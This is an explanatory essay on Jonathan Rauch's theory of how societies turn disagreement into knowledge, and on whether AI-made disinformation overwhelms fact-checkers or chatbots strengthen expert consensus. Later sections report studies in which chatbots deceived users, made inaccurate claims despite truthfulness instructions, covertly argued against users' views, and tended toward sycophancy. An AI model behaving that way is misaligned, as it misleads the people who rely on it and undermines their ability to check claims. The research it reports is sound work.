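# Jonathan Rauch's "Constitution of Knowledge" and Artificial Intelligence

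## What Rauch means by the constitution of knowledge

The constitution of knowledge is Jonathan Rauch's name for the rules, norms and institutions that a society uses to turn disagreement into shared knowledge. Rauch is an American journalist and a senior fellow at the Brookings Institution, a policy research organisation in Washington. Brookings' press published his book *The Constitution of Knowledge: A Defense of Truth* in June 2021.

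The book takes up an old problem of social epistemology, the study of how groups of people come to know things. In *The Constitution of Knowledge* (2018), the essay in the quarterly *National Affairs* from which the book grew, Rauch asked whether the government should send Elvis Presley a Social Security check, since some Americans believe he is alive. Somebody has to settle which beliefs courts, schools and agencies will act on, so Rauch asks "who should decide who gets to decide?" Plato wanted a philosopher king. Societies have relied on oracles, priests with a holy text or a ruling party. Rauch thinks most of these methods are terrible because they rest on authority, violence or both.

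Rauch argues that nobody in particular should decide what is true. Citizens need not agree on the facts, and in a free society they won't, but he argues that a critical mass of them must agree on how to test a claim and who does the testing. He dates this arrangement to the aftermath of Europe's wars of religion, when philosophers such as John Locke and the first experimental scientists began to insist that people win arguments by showing evidence others can inspect, not by killing or exiling their opponents.

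### Why free speech is not enough

Rauch had argued for much of this view almost thirty years earlier in *Kindly Inquisitors* (1993). That book defends free speech on the ground that open criticism lets a society sort fact from fiction, a process Rauch calls "liberal science". The 2018 essay added the comparison with the US Constitution and an account of online trolling. The 2021 book emphasises institutions. In a passage reprinted on the economics website Econlib, Rauch writes that the enemies of liberal science now attack its "institutions and norms" rather than individuals.

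The same emphasis explains why Rauch finds the phrase "marketplace of ideas" incomplete. In Klutsey and Rauch's interview *Defending the Constitution of Knowledge*, he says most Americans would name that marketplace as the source of knowledge, and he traces the image to Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes in 1919. It suggests that true ideas will win if people can say what they like. Rauch likes the image as far as it goes, but he sees the point of a question undergraduates always ask, which is why the true idea should win when shoppers buy so many bad products. Calling American government a "marketplace of votes" would be incomplete in the same way, because it would leave out the courts, the checks and balances and everything else that stands between a vote and a law.

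Rauch's case against unstructured talk is partly psychological. In a well-known 1951 experiment, volunteers had to say which of three lines matched a fourth. Those who did this alone always got it right. When volunteers sat with seven confederates of the experimenter who all gave the same wrong answer, they went along about a third of the time, and three quarters of them did so at least once. Some said afterwards that they had known the answer was wrong, while others had begun to suspect an optical illusion. Rauch infers that people talking freely among friends may believe they are checking their views when they are only bringing them into agreement. An experiment with a trivial question about lines can't establish all of that, but it does show that including more people in a discussion doesn't necessarily lead to more checking.

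Rauch finds a model for the missing structure in James Madison, who in his telling designed the US Constitution to force compromise. Madison expected politicians to be zealous, so he made it impossible for anyone to make law without persuading rivals. Rauch sees science working in the same way. A researcher may be dogmatic and wrong (Einstein, he notes, rejected quantum physics to the end) as long as they have to persuade people with different biases and move on to something else after losing the argument. Having to persuade others helps expose errors because people see other people's mistakes more easily than their own.

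In the 2018 essay, Rauch compares the constitution of knowledge to a political constitution in detail. Peer review and replication are the checks and balances, specialisation is the separation of powers, and citations are the votes. He also insists that it is more than an analogy. On the podcast The Jim Rutt Show in early 2025, he said that the constitution of knowledge actually exists and that institutions have written down parts of it, such as the American Association of University Professors' handbook of academic standards and the ethics codes that newspaper editors began to adopt in the 1910s. Jansen (2023), in *Jonathan Rauch, The Constitution of Knowledge*, observes that Rauch uses "constitution" both literally and by analogy. The literal sense is weaker because, although the codes exist, each binds a single profession, and Rauch's own rules rule out a supreme court with authority over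 them all.

### The two rules

There are two of these rules, and both go back to *Kindly Inquisitors*. Comment's *Beyond the Constitution of Knowledge*, a magazine review of the 2021 book, gives Rauch's short wording of them:

- The fallibilist rule: "no one gets the final say".
- The empirical rule: "no one has personal authority".

Under the fallibilist rule, a claim counts as knowledge only as long as it survives criticism, and nobody may close the discussion. Rauch presents this as a reply to the sceptics of the sixteenth century, who argued that people cannot know anything because they can always be mistaken. Fallibilists agreed that people can always be mistaken but denied that this makes knowledge impossible. The rule does not oblige anyone to prove gravity repeatedly or to debate a Holocaust denier. A claim that many people have tested in many ways is strongly presumed true, and overturning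 it requires strong new evidence.

The empirical rule makes the speaker's identity irrelevant. Other people must be able to check a claim for themselves and get the same result. A private revelation can't establish a claim, since nobody else can consult it, and neither can the speaker's rank. Early in 2017 the White House press secretary, Sean Spicer, passed on President Trump's opinion of the official job figures: "They may have been phony in the past, but it's very real now." Nobody was suggesting that the Bureau of Labor Statistics had improved its methods, so the remark made the truth of the figures depend on who was president.

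Rauch says that no one has personal authority, but he also lists "credentials matter" among the network's norms. He told Klutsey that researchers would ignore him if he announced that the CIA was controlling his brain through his fillings, partly because he has no standing to say it. These ideas are compatible if credentials determine only who gets a hearing, since a doctorate may get a claim read but does not make it true. In practice this distinction is hard to maintain, because nobody can test a claim that nobody reads, and Rauch concedes that scientists have dismissed important ideas they should have taken up.

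### Who belongs

Rauch calls the people and institutions that follow these rules the "reality-based community." He includes scholars and scientists, journalists, courts and lawyers, police and intelligence analysts, and the parts of government that deal with facts, such as statistical offices. They belong because their work requires them to test competing accounts and answer for their mistakes. Membership depends on conduct, so people outside these professions can also take part, as amateur astronomers and geologists have for centuries. But the core members are professionals, because scholars and reporters need years of training, which Rauch thinks only institutions can provide.

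The norms vary by profession. Scientists show their data and methods and invite others to repeat the experiment. Reporters answer to an editor who asks, "have you checked this?", and newsrooms are accountable for what they publish. In 2017, for example, CNN fired three senior journalists for getting a story wrong. Trump gloated that this exposed the network as fake news, but Rauch thought it showed that CNN was not fake news.

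In law, people who present facts to a court must answer for errors in them. Rauch recounted one such case in a December 2021 article on the FBI's investigation of the Trump campaign. The Justice Department's inspector general reviewed more than a million pages of documents and found that the investigation was proper, but that the FBI had made misstatements when it sought to put one person under surveillance. An FBI lawyer was convicted of a felony. In government, officials do not change a finding to please a superior. Rauch's example is a weather forecast that Trump tried to change during his first term, which Rauch says scientists at the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration refused to do.

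### How a claim becomes knowledge

Rauch pictures the process as a funnel, wide at the end where people propose ideas and narrow at the end where a few come out as knowledge. Suppose a chemist suspects that a common preservative raises blood pressure. She can say so to anyone, since nobody needs permission to propose a hypothesis. If the idea contradicted everything known about the substance, other researchers would probably ignore it. In this case it doesn't, and she runs a trial, writes it up with her data and sources, and sends it to a journal, whose reviewers demand a larger sample before they accept it.

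Once the researcher publishes her claim, others begin to argue over it. Scientists at one laboratory, who expect her to be wrong, repeat the trial and find no effect. Scientists at another find the effect only in people with kidney disease. A narrower claim, which neither side began with, now fits all the results. A reporter pitches the story, and an editor asks who else has confirmed it. A food regulator reads the studies and orders a warning label. The manufacturer sues, and lawyers cross-examine experts for both sides. Rauch calls each of these places a node. The people at each node judge the claim by their own standards, then pass it on or drop it. A claim that gets through enough nodes ends up in textbooks.

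It is still open to challenge there. Ten years later, somebody shows that the meals in the successful trials were full of salt. The journal corrects the paper, publishers revise the textbooks, and the regulator withdraws the label. The chemist keeps her job, which matters a good deal to Rauch. He likes Karl Popper's remark that scientists kill their hypotheses instead of each other. Most guesses are wrong, and people are free to keep guessing when they lose only the argument.

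Real corrections can take longer, and far more harm can be done before they come. On The Jim Rutt Show, Rauch, who is gay, discussed the claim that homosexuality is a disease that therapy can treat. By his account, medicine joined government, employers, police and churches in a campaign against homosexuality that lasted fifty years or more, and doctors used lobotomies and electric shocks. He credits the change to free speech, which let gay people without money or power set better ideas beside the bad ones and argue for them. The story is good evidence for keeping the wide end of the funnel open. It also shows that the narrow end can let an error through and keep it for decades, while the people it harms do much of the correcting.

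Rauch distinguishes knowledge from truth. Knowledge is what the network accepts at a given time, and each claim in it is only conditionally true, unless and until someone debunks it. The network aims at truth, which Rauch says scientists get closer to but never reach. The network may accept a false claim, and a correct hypothesis that nobody has tested is not yet knowledge.

Rauch takes the idea that knowledge exists in a network of minds, never in one mind alone, from the nineteenth-century American philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce. A man writing equations alone in a garret in Bern might be Einstein or a madman, and nobody can tell which until other people examine the equations. Rauch's slogan on the Brookings Institution's page for *The Constitution of Knowledge*, "our social system for turning disagreement into truth", is slightly stronger than the fallibilist rule allows.

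### Disinformation and social coercion

Rauch names two threats to the system. One is disinformation, which, as he uses the word, tries to make people disbelieve everything and conclude that all sources lie, whereas ordinary propaganda tries to make them believe something. One technique is the firehose of falsehood, a stream of more false claims than anyone can check. Another is trolling, which Rauch defines as hijacking attention. Members of the reality-based community normally ignore nonsense, but that defence fails when the nonsense is an insult to their own group or an accusation of murder from a president, because people rush to rebut it and so repeat it.

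Social coercion, or "cancel culture", works on the other end of the funnel. Critics in the reality-based community would attack only a view, but pressure groups punish the person who holds it with the loss of friends, reputation or work. At the launch event for *The Constitution of Knowledge* (Brookings Institution, 2021), Rauch said that 60 per cent of Americans report keeping quiet about their political views for fear of social consequences, and that a third worry about losing a job or career opportunities. Those figures measure fear, not how many false claims have survived because of it. Rauch is concerned because when everyone agrees, or pretends to, no one is left to find the shared mistake. By 2025 he was naming diversity of viewpoint as a condition of the whole system, along with free speech and what he calls the discipline of fact, and he thought some university departments had lost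 that diversity.

The reviewer for Comment, who writes as a religious believer, thinks both threats grow out of Rauch's own rules. People who learn that there is never a final say may give up on truth altogether, and people who learn to reject authority may start to see oppressors everywhere. The reviewer presents this progression as natural but cites no evidence for it, and while it may fit some lonely young trolls, it hardly fits a Russian propaganda office. The reviewer also makes an objection that is harder to answer, which is that infection rates can inform decisions about whom to vaccinate first or how long to keep children isolated, but can't settle them, because they depend on values. Rauch grants that his constitution has limits and leaves room for faith and tradition, though he would keep them out of the funding of medical research. The reviewer doubts that public decisions can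 be divided so neatly.

### What Rauch has said about AI

In setting out the constitution of knowledge, Rauch says very little about artificial intelligence, and he never applies the two rules to a machine. In the 2018 essay, published four years before ChatGPT, he repeats a forecast by the digital-media critic Frederic Filloux of "weaponized artificial intelligence propaganda", in which swarms of bots would deliver fake or hyperpartisan content to the particular people it suited. The passage is an aside in an argument about human trolls and social media.

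In May 2024 Rauch wrote a short piece for a *Reason* magazine feature, Brin, Hanson and Godwin (2024), *Is AI Like the Internet, or Something Stranger?* He compared HAL 9000, the murderous ship's computer in the film *2001*, with the docile one in *Star Trek*. He asked whether the future held "annihilation or annoyance" and judged that we can foresee it little better than the screenwriters of the 1960s could. He did not mention truth-seeking institutions. The contribution closest to his book is by the novelist David Brin, who proposes, without mentioning Rauch, that people have AI systems point out each other's faults, much as they already do with lawyers.

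Rauch made his most substantial remark about AI on The Jim Rutt Show in early 2025. Rutt had described a troll who puts out sixteen versions of a story and knows within ten minutes which of them works. Rauch replied that AI automates this work, so a propagandist can generate a million pieces of disinformation, see at once which ones catch on, and concentrate on those. He called this a real epistemic challenge. Part of the worry is volume, but a liar can also keep changing a story until it catches on, which an honest reporter can't do.

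Rauch discussed disinformation at length in September 2025 on The David Frum Show's *The Fight for Truth* (2025), but the episode's published notes do not mention AI. AI came up again in August 2026, near the end of a podcast conversation about the troubles of liberalism, Lindsey (2026), *Responding to the crisis of liberalism, Jonathan Rauch*, this time in connection with jobs. A consultant whom Rauch knows had dismissed all but one of his junior analysts because AI did the work better. Rauch asked how he would now train the person who supervises junior analysts. The consultant said that he worried about it but was not in a position to deal with it yet. Rauch did not connect the story to his book, but it is relevant because scholars, reporters and government statisticians also learn to catch errors by first working in junior roles.

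## Whether AI-made falsehood can overwhelm the checkers

Rauch fears a propagandist with a million drafts partly because reporters, courts and laboratories can check only so much. Policy researchers discuss that limit as a matter of epistemic security, their term for a society's ability to produce, share and act on reliable information, which they aim to protect.

Elizabeth Seger and colleagues set out the idea of epistemic security in *Tackling threats to informed decision making in democratic societies*, a 2020 report for the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI. They call a society epistemically secure if it reliably averts threats to the processes by which people produce, distribute, acquire and assess reliable information. They argue that information has never been easier to get, but that adversaries and "blunderers" can also interfere with it more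 easily, and that readers find it harder to tell which sources deserve trust. *Epistemic Security for Crisis Resilience*, a 2026 report by Seger and colleagues for the British think tank Demos, defines epistemic security as a society's collective "ability to yield and deal in reliable and trustworthy information".

Rauch believes that the constitution of knowledge, a set of rules and institutions, produces the capacity called epistemic security. A government might try to protect that capacity by breaking the rules, for instance by letting one ministry decide during an emergency which reports are true. Full Fact (2026), a British fact-checking charity, complains that no single institution in the UK has the job of keeping reliable information visible and trusted when it matters most. An office that published confirmed facts quickly would fit Rauch's scheme, but not if it also settled disputed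 facts for everybody, because the fallibilist rule gives no one the final say. This is an inference from the rule, as Rauch has not discussed the proposal.

Seger seems to have reached the idea independently. The 2020 report came out eight months before Rauch's book, and Seger does not mention Rauch in two later articles for general readers, *Exploring epistemic security* (2022) and *Why Crisis Resilience Depends on Epistemic Security* (2026).

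Seger worries mainly about emergencies, when a correction that takes two days may be useless. In September 2025 Demos and a security centre at the Turing Institute gathered 30 experts to work through four invented crises. In one, hostile states gradually undermine confidence in British banks. Thieves then take small sums from some accounts, trolls present the thefts as proof of a cover-up, and deepfakes of trusted financial figures add to the panic. Customers withdraw so much that one bank needs help from the Treasury, which seems to confirm the rumour.

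An invented crisis doesn't show how likely a real one is, but Seger also cites a real case. In 2019, false rumours on WhatsApp led Metro Bank customers to withdraw their money, although the bank was solvent. The rumours were believable because the bank's share price had fallen. Spreading them didn't require AI, and they did damage faster than anyone could have checked them. AI could make such failures more common by multiplying false claims, making true evidence easier to deny, and arguing with people one at a time.

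### More claims than anyone can check

The firehose of falsehood exhausts the people who check claims. Suppose a newsroom can check 20 claims a day. It can check half of 40 false claims but only a twentieth of 400, which leaves 380 unchecked instead of 20. Doubling the staff would raise the share checked only to a tenth. AI speeds up some checking too, but somebody still has to call the witness, whereas producing a new false claim now takes almost no effort.

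The computer scientist Emilio Ferrara, who does not mention Rauch, adds in *The Generative AI Paradox* (2026) that a propagandist can write a different version of a claim for each small group. A rebuttal may then never reach the people who saw the claim. If the newsroom's 400 claims go to 400 separate audiences, most readers of the 20 corrections it manages may never have seen the original claims.

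That arithmetic holds only if every false claim matters equally, but most reach few people. If five of the 400 reach nearly all the readers, a newsroom that identifies and checks those five has done most of its job with a quarter of its capacity. Volume is more dangerous when checkers can't predict which claims will spread, or when a false claim arrives through a channel people already trust.

*LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms* (Ahmed, 2026) describes an Iranian operation that OpenAI reported stopping in October 2026. The operatives used ChatGPT to invent seven reporters and write almost 100 fabricated stories under their names, which they tried to place in small and medium-sized outlets around the world. Some legitimate outlets published the stories. The number of stories was small, and the operation succeeded as far as it did because editors did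 not find out who the reporters were, as they should have.

Ahmed and colleagues at the Brennan Center, a law and policy institute in New York, tested popular chatbots between February and August 2026. The chatbots consistently pushed back against election conspiracy theories, but most could not recognise AI-generated images, audio or video, even when they had made it themselves. These results suggest that chatbots would be more useful to the newsroom for checking familiar rumours than for checking new pictures.

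### The liar's dividend

Convincing fakes also help people who want to deny something real. This effect, called the liar's dividend, predates the current tools. Seger noted in 2022 that people had used claims about faked videos to justify a coup in Gabon and to clear a Malaysian cabinet minister. During the 2026 American campaign, Josephine Walker reported in *AI is making it harder to trust your own eyes this election* that experts worried voters would start to doubt what was real as well as fall for fakes.

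Ferrara argues that such doubt may be rational. Courts, banks and newsrooms used to be able to treat a recording or a document as evidence because it was expensive to forge. AI has made forgery cheap, so a convincing clip is now weaker evidence that the event happened. Suppose a viewer can't tell a good fake from a real clip and believes every convincing one. If one in a hundred is fake, the viewer is right 99 times in 100. If half are fake, the viewer is right only half the time, and someone with no time to investigate has good reason to ignore the clip. But a viewer who ignores every clip ignores the real ones too, and a politician caught on camera can call the video a fake.

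Ferrara uses the term "epistemic tax" for the resulting extra work of establishing who said what and which documents are real. Companies already do some of this work. After AI-made expense receipts became more common in 2025, they began to replace quick human checks with automated detection and comparison against other records.

Rauch says that disinformation aims to make people disbelieve everything. If Ferrara is right, people could reach that state by sensible reasoning, without a propagandist, though neither writer draws this connection. Such disbelief differs from the doubt that the fallibilist rule requires, because Ferrara's viewer has stopped testing claims, while a fallibilist keeps testing them and accepts those that pass for the time being.

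Yet several of Ferrara's cases show people at risk of believing too much. In early 2024 an employee in Hong Kong joined a video meeting with what looked like senior colleagues and authorised large transfers to fraudsters. Before the New Hampshire primary that year, voters received calls discouraging them from voting, in an AI imitation of a well-known politician's voice. Ferrara expects false denials to become more common and corrections to take longer, but gives no figures for either.

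Part of Ferrara's remedy is to rely less on how a clip looks and more on the procedure that produced it. A camera or newsroom can attach a cryptographic signature that records a file's provenance, or where it came from. A signature can raise confidence in a clip, but a missing one doesn't show that the clip is fake, and signatures often disappear as people copy and repost files.

*In Post-Authenticity AI Age, Knowledge Institutions Matter More than Ever* (Wihbey, 2025) objects that provenance systems are "only as credible as the institutions that validate them". Viewers of a signed clip must trust the signer instead of the clip itself, and universities, newspapers and scientific bodies are losing money and public confidence. Wihbey, a media scholar at Northeastern University, also thinks that many people online no longer care whether a clip is authentic if it fits what they already believe.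 He wants platforms to subsidise journalism at arm's length and give priority to verified sources. He does not mention Rauch, but he shares Rauch's view that knowledge depends on institutions.

Ferrara and Wihbey fear different publics, one that doubts everything and one that doesn't care. A signed label may help the first, if it trusts the signer, but it is useless to the second. The label can be useful even if everyone else ignores it, because a picture editor or a bank clerk can check a video's signature before deciding whether to act on it.

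### Persuasion in private

The strongest evidence that AI can change minds comes from *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), which reports four experiments with 6,923 people. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, had a text conversation that typically lasted 14 minutes, and then rated their agreement again. The researchers did not tell them whether they were talking to a person or an AI. A control group chatted with an AI about something non-political.

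| Human persuaders | Points they moved opinion, against the control group | Points by which AI beat them |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top performers from a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |

The debaters, four of them world champions, chose the topics, did about eight hours of paid research and competed for a top prize of £1,000. Most later returned for eight hours of coaching, in which they could practise against the AI and see what it would have written in their place. They did slightly better afterwards, but the improvement was not statistically significant.

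The AI lost its lead only when the researchers limited it to roughly the length and speed of the coached debaters' replies, and the two then tied. Normally it wrote 294 words per reply, almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. The limits cut its checkable claims from about 37 per conversation to about 12. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the number of claims accounted for 89 per cent of the variation in persuasive effect, while the number of accurate claims accounted for only 75 per cent. Participants were hardly any more likely to feel that their partner had made things up when a larger share of the claims was false.

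This is the firehose of falsehood within a single conversation. It is harder for Rauch's network to deal with (Rauch has not discussed the case), because the empirical rule depends on other people being able to check a claim. Thousands of readers could challenge a false statement in a newspaper, but only the user can challenge one in a private chat, and the user has another 36 statements to read.

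In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) had models argue for or against a conspiracy theory with 3,996 Americans who were unsure about it. Models that were allowed to lie could raise belief substantially as well as lower it, and the truth had no consistent advantage. But later corrections reversed the increase in belief, an instruction to give only accurate information greatly weakened it, and one model, GPT-5.2, almost always refused to promote the conspiracy.

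Chatbots can also make inaccurate claims without anyone intending it. Researchers had chatbots argue for leading candidates during national elections in the United States, Canada and Poland. Nature Asia reported that facts and evidence persuaded voters more than talk about personality, but that models arguing for candidates on the right made more inaccurate claims in all three countries. Two political scientists who commented on the study pointed out that this happened even though the chatbots had been explicitly told to stay truthful.

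When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again five to ten months later, most of the AI's effect had worn off. It had dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. In the fourth experiment, people decided how much of a £1 bonus to give to charity. Those who had talked to the AI gave about 21 pence more on average than the control group, and those who had talked to professional fundraisers gave about 7 pence more. A few months later, neither the AI nor the fundraisers had a detectable effect on a new donation.

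### Getting anyone to listen

Sceptics accept these results but doubt that they matter much outside the laboratory. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet*, argues that the hard part is getting people's attention. Researchers pay participants to sit through the argument, while a propagandist's audience can leave. Simon cites an estimate that AI persuasion costs between $48 and $75 per persuaded voter once the price of reaching people is included, which is usefully cheaper than the $100 for traditional campaigning but far from free.

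Demand also limits how much influence AI-made falsehood can have. There was already more falsehood online than anyone could read, and people tend to choose what suits them. On this view, another million false stories would mostly compete with the existing ones for the same readers.

An experiment published in November 2026 supports the sceptics. For *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) gave 3,160 people a chatbot to use for eight weeks. One group's chatbot covertly argued against their view of an economic policy whenever the topic came up naturally. Another group used an ordinary chatbot and then had a single openly persuasive conversation. The covert arguments moved opinion by the equivalent of 1 percentage point, and the open conversation moved it by 21. The researchers conclude that earlier experiments probably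 overstate the danger to democracy, since a chatbot can't force its users into a debate.

The American midterm elections that month point the same way, though less clearly. In early October, Ridout and Franz (2026) published their count in *We’ve tracked $80M of spending on almost 170 AI‑generated political ads*. It works out at roughly $470,000 per ad, most of which presumably paid for airtime, since AI footage is cheap to make. Later in October, Chris Walker (2026) reported in *More Than $137 Million Has Been Spent on AI-Generated Political Ads* that the vast majority of the ads came from Republican campaigns and put Democratic opponents in fictional scenes. Raw Story (2026) added in *GOP goes wild on deep fake campaign ads* that most of the ads did not disclose that they were AI-made.

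Republicans then lost heavily. Javaid (2026), in *AI-generated political ads didn't sway voters but they're probably not going anywhere*, reported that James Talarico, one of the most deepfaked candidates, won the Senate race in Texas. His win makes it hard to believe that the fakes were decisive there, but nobody knows what his margin would have been without them, so they may still have had some effect.

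Tadepalli (2026) gives the bluntest version of the sceptics' case in *Where is all the AI persuasion?* Every campaign and intelligence agency can now use a machine that beats champion debaters, so its influence should be visible somewhere, but Tadepalli finds no evidence of it.

One reply is that distribution is changing, because hundreds of millions of people already talk to chatbots every week. Campaigns have begun to use chatbots to talk with voters, and *Political Campaigns Are Using Generative AI for Conversations with Voters* (Bayar 2026) warns that voters may receive false information, or promises the campaign doesn't endorse. The one-point result is also less comforting if a company or government could produce the same shift in everyone who uses a popular chatbot, since smaller shifts can decide elections. But the experiment measured views on one policy, not votes, and a view on a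 tax is probably easier to change than party loyalty.

The sceptics' argument also has little bearing on the liar's dividend. A politician who calls a real video fake only needs voters to know that such fakes exist, even if none has reached a large audience.

Fact-checkers could be falling behind even if fabricated stories don't change how people vote. Voters may ignore a hundred fabricated stories that still take fact-checkers a week to check, and a single afternoon of doubt was enough to make Metro Bank's customers start queuing. Ferrara proposes measuring how long people take to agree on whether a clip is authentic, how many of those who saw it also see the rebuttal, and how much work the checking requires. These measurements would directly test whether fact-checkers are falling behind, which opinion surveys and election results can't do.

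## Whether a chatbot can belong to the reality-based community

The technology that lets propagandists mass-produce false stories can also answer readers who doubt them. Dan Williams, an academic philosopher, argued in March 2026 that chatbots will return to experts some of the influence that social media took from them. His essay, *How AI Will Reshape Public Opinion*, appeared in his newsletter, Conspicuous Cognition.

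### The technocratising argument

Social media let anyone publish, so views that editors and officials had kept out gained influence, conspiracy theories and quack science among them. Williams calls it a democratising technology. He calls large language models, the systems behind chatbots, "a technocratising force", because they shift influence back towards expert opinion. His argument, which Roper (2026) quotes at length in *Can AI save the integrity of our news systems?*, depends on three premises:

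1. Chatbots mostly repeat the evidence and the consensus of experts.
2. People consult chatbots and believe the answers.
3. Companies make more money from accurate answers than from partisan or misleading ones.

If all three are true, public opinion moves towards the experts' views without censorship. The news site Hvylya reports that Williams compares chatbots to the "intelligence bureaus" that the journalist Walter Lippmann proposed about a century ago. Lippmann thought the modern world was too big for citizens to know at first hand, and wanted official bodies to gather the facts scientifically and explain them.

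The journalist Dylan Matthews makes a similar argument about agreement in *Pro-social media*. He argues that some media make people's views of the world diverge, as the printing press did when it let readers compare contradictory texts side by side. Others make those views converge, as television did in the mid-1960s, when 90 per cent of the American sets in use at dinner time were tuned to one of three network newscasts. Matthews puts chatbots in the second group because they behave in much the same way for everyone until a user gives them context.

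Matthews's main example is Grok, the chatbot that Elon Musk's company xAI built into the social network X. After an immigration agent shot and killed Renee Good in her car in Minneapolis, people on X argued over whether she had been trying to run him over. Some asked Grok, which answered that she had not. This annoyed many conservatives in the thread. Matthews does not mention Rauch.

In *Social media is populist and polarising; AI may be the opposite*, a March 2026 *Financial Times* article, Burn-Murdoch used tens of thousands of survey responses on policy and society to test how the main chatbots steer political conversations. All of them nudged people away from the most extreme positions, even when they had information about the user's politics. They almost never agreed with claims about rigged elections or vaccines causing autism, which people who post on social media endorse more often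 than the general population does.

A rebuttal in UnHerd (2026) calls this analysis "at best, questionable". One difficulty is that Grok nudged people towards the centre-right, while ChatGPT, Gemini and the Chinese model DeepSeek nudged them towards the centre-left. Where those positions rest on different factual beliefs, the chatbots can't all be repeating what experts think. A chatbot could also move people towards moderate opinion without moving them towards expert opinion, or the reverse.

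### How accurate the answers are

EBU's *Largest study of its kind shows AI assistants misrepresent news content* (2025) reports the broadest test of the first premise, a study of chatbots' answers about news. The European Broadcasting Union and the BBC had journalists from 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries judge more than 3,000 answers from four chatbots. The journalists found at least one significant problem in 45 per cent of the answers. Sourcing was the most common fault, with missing, misleading or wrong attributions in 31 per cent of answers, while 20 per cent had major inaccuracies such as invented details or outdated information. Gemini did worst, with significant problems in 76 per cent of its answers.

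The judges worked for organisations that compete with chatbots for an audience, and companies have since replaced the models the judges tested. More recent audits suggest that chatbots' main weakness has changed. Jordaan (2026), in *Three separate audits, three research teams, one common failure*, reports that chatbots can get the facts right but still fail on context and judgement, in ways that subtly lend legitimacy to conspiracy theories.

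A chatbot's behaviour when it doesn't know the answer also matters. Suppose a bold chatbot and a cautious one each answer 60 questions in 100 correctly. On the other 40, the bold one gives 24 wrong answers and admits ignorance 16 times, while the cautious one gives two wrong answers and admits ignorance 38 times. A user who can't tell which answers are guesses is much safer with the cautious chatbot, even though both give the same number of correct answers.

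Experts disagree about live political disputes. *Fact-check?* (2026) describes a test in which three professional fact-checkers rated 188 posts that users of X had asked chatbots to check. Grok agreed with a fact-checker 57.9 per cent of the time, about as often as the fact-checkers agreed with one another (59.3 per cent). But if trained checkers disagree on about two posts in five, there is often no consensus for a chatbot to repeat, and a chatbot that gives a confident verdict hides this disagreement from the user.

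### Whether people ask, and believe

Abu-Fadel's *AI information gateway use grows, but audiences still reject AI-made news* (2026) reports a survey by the Reuters Institute, a journalism research centre at Oxford, in which 38 per cent of respondents across nine countries had used generative AI to get information in the past week, up from 24 per cent a year earlier. News is a small part of this use. According to the University of Oxford, the institute's separate survey of almost 100,000 people in 48 markets found that 10 per cent used chatbots for news each week, up from 7 per cent.

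Trust is lower than Williams's argument needs, at least for now. Nation Thailand's *Social media overtakes news websites as AI reshapes global media* reports that 20 per cent of respondents trust AI answers about news, compared with 37 per cent who trust the news in general. NewscastStudio's *Reuters Institute releases 2026 Digital News Report* (2026) puts trust in AI answers at 44 per cent among people who already use chatbots. Using chatbots may build trust in them, or people who already trust chatbots may be more likely to use them. The spread of chatbots will make more people believe them only if use builds trust.

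The experiments on conspiracy theories are better evidence, because they measure belief directly. In 2024 Costello and colleagues had people who believed a conspiracy theory discuss it with a chatbot that argued against it. *Just the Facts* (2026) reports the resulting drops in belief as 0.79 and 1.15 standard deviations, which are unusually large for an attempt to change minds.

*Just the Facts* then varied the conversation to find out why it works. Belief still fell when researchers told participants that the AI was trying to persuade them, framed the exchange as a debate, halved the length of the replies or replaced the dialogue with a single tailored message. The effect shrank substantially only when they instructed the AI to persuade without factual evidence and arguments. Rapport, storytelling and appeals to empathy seem to have mattered less.

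Old theories might be easier to refute, since a model's training data includes decades of replies to them. *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* (2026) therefore covered two recent events, the first attempt to assassinate Donald Trump and the killing of the activist Charlie Kirk. In the Kirk experiment, the dialogue raised trust in the official explanation, and it worked somewhat better on people who initially believed the conspiracy more strongly. It did not change support for political violence, but hardly anyone supported violence to begin with.

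These results show that a chatbot can correct a false belief when someone discusses that belief with it, but not that believers will choose to do so. Hanania (2026), a columnist who defends Williams's argument without mentioning Rauch, thinks that many will. He cites a study in which the economist Thomas Renault and colleagues examined 1.67 million requests for Grok or its rival Perplexity to check posts on X. Republican-leaning accounts were more likely to ask, although the chatbots more often found Republicans' posts untrue. Hanania takes this as a sign that people who distrust institutions will still consult a chatbot. However, some users were not in doubt when they asked, since *Fact-check?* notes that users sometimes tag the chatbot to mock the post's author.

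### What the companies earn money from

Williams's third premise is that a company hoping to profit from putting "expert-level intelligence in everyone's hands" can't also sell partisan nonsense, and that dangerous or plainly false answers expose it to lawsuits and embarrassment. Social media companies, by contrast, profited from whatever held people's attention.

In *Social media polarized us. AI is about to make it worse*, which does not mention Rauch either, the psychologist Eli Finkel and the management scholar William Brady expect AI companies to follow the same path as social media companies. They recall that Facebook replaced its chronological feed in 2009 with one sorted by popularity. The company wanted people to spend more time on the site, and divisive posts kept them there, though it did not set out to polarise anyone. OpenAI began to show advertisements in ChatGPT in early 2026,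 and within six weeks they were earning more than $100 million a year at an annualised rate. OpenAI says that advertisements do not influence the answers. Brady and Finkel reply that the business can change even if advertisers don't alter any answer, because a company paid for attention gradually designs its product to hold attention, and people seldom return to a product that contradicts them.

Chatbots already tend toward sycophancy, or telling users what they want to hear, which would suit such a business. This is Matthews's main doubt, since a chatbot that has absorbed enough of one user's context may end up supporting that user's delusions. He thinks this happens to a minority, but admits he doesn't know.

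Brady and Finkel also object that the conspiracy experiments used chatbots designed to challenge people. *Just the Facts* partly answers this objection. Belief fell just as much when the researchers told the AI to inform participants instead of persuading them, so an informative chatbot may be enough. But a company that wanted longer sessions could make its chatbot less informative as well as less argumentative, so the objection about incentives still applies.

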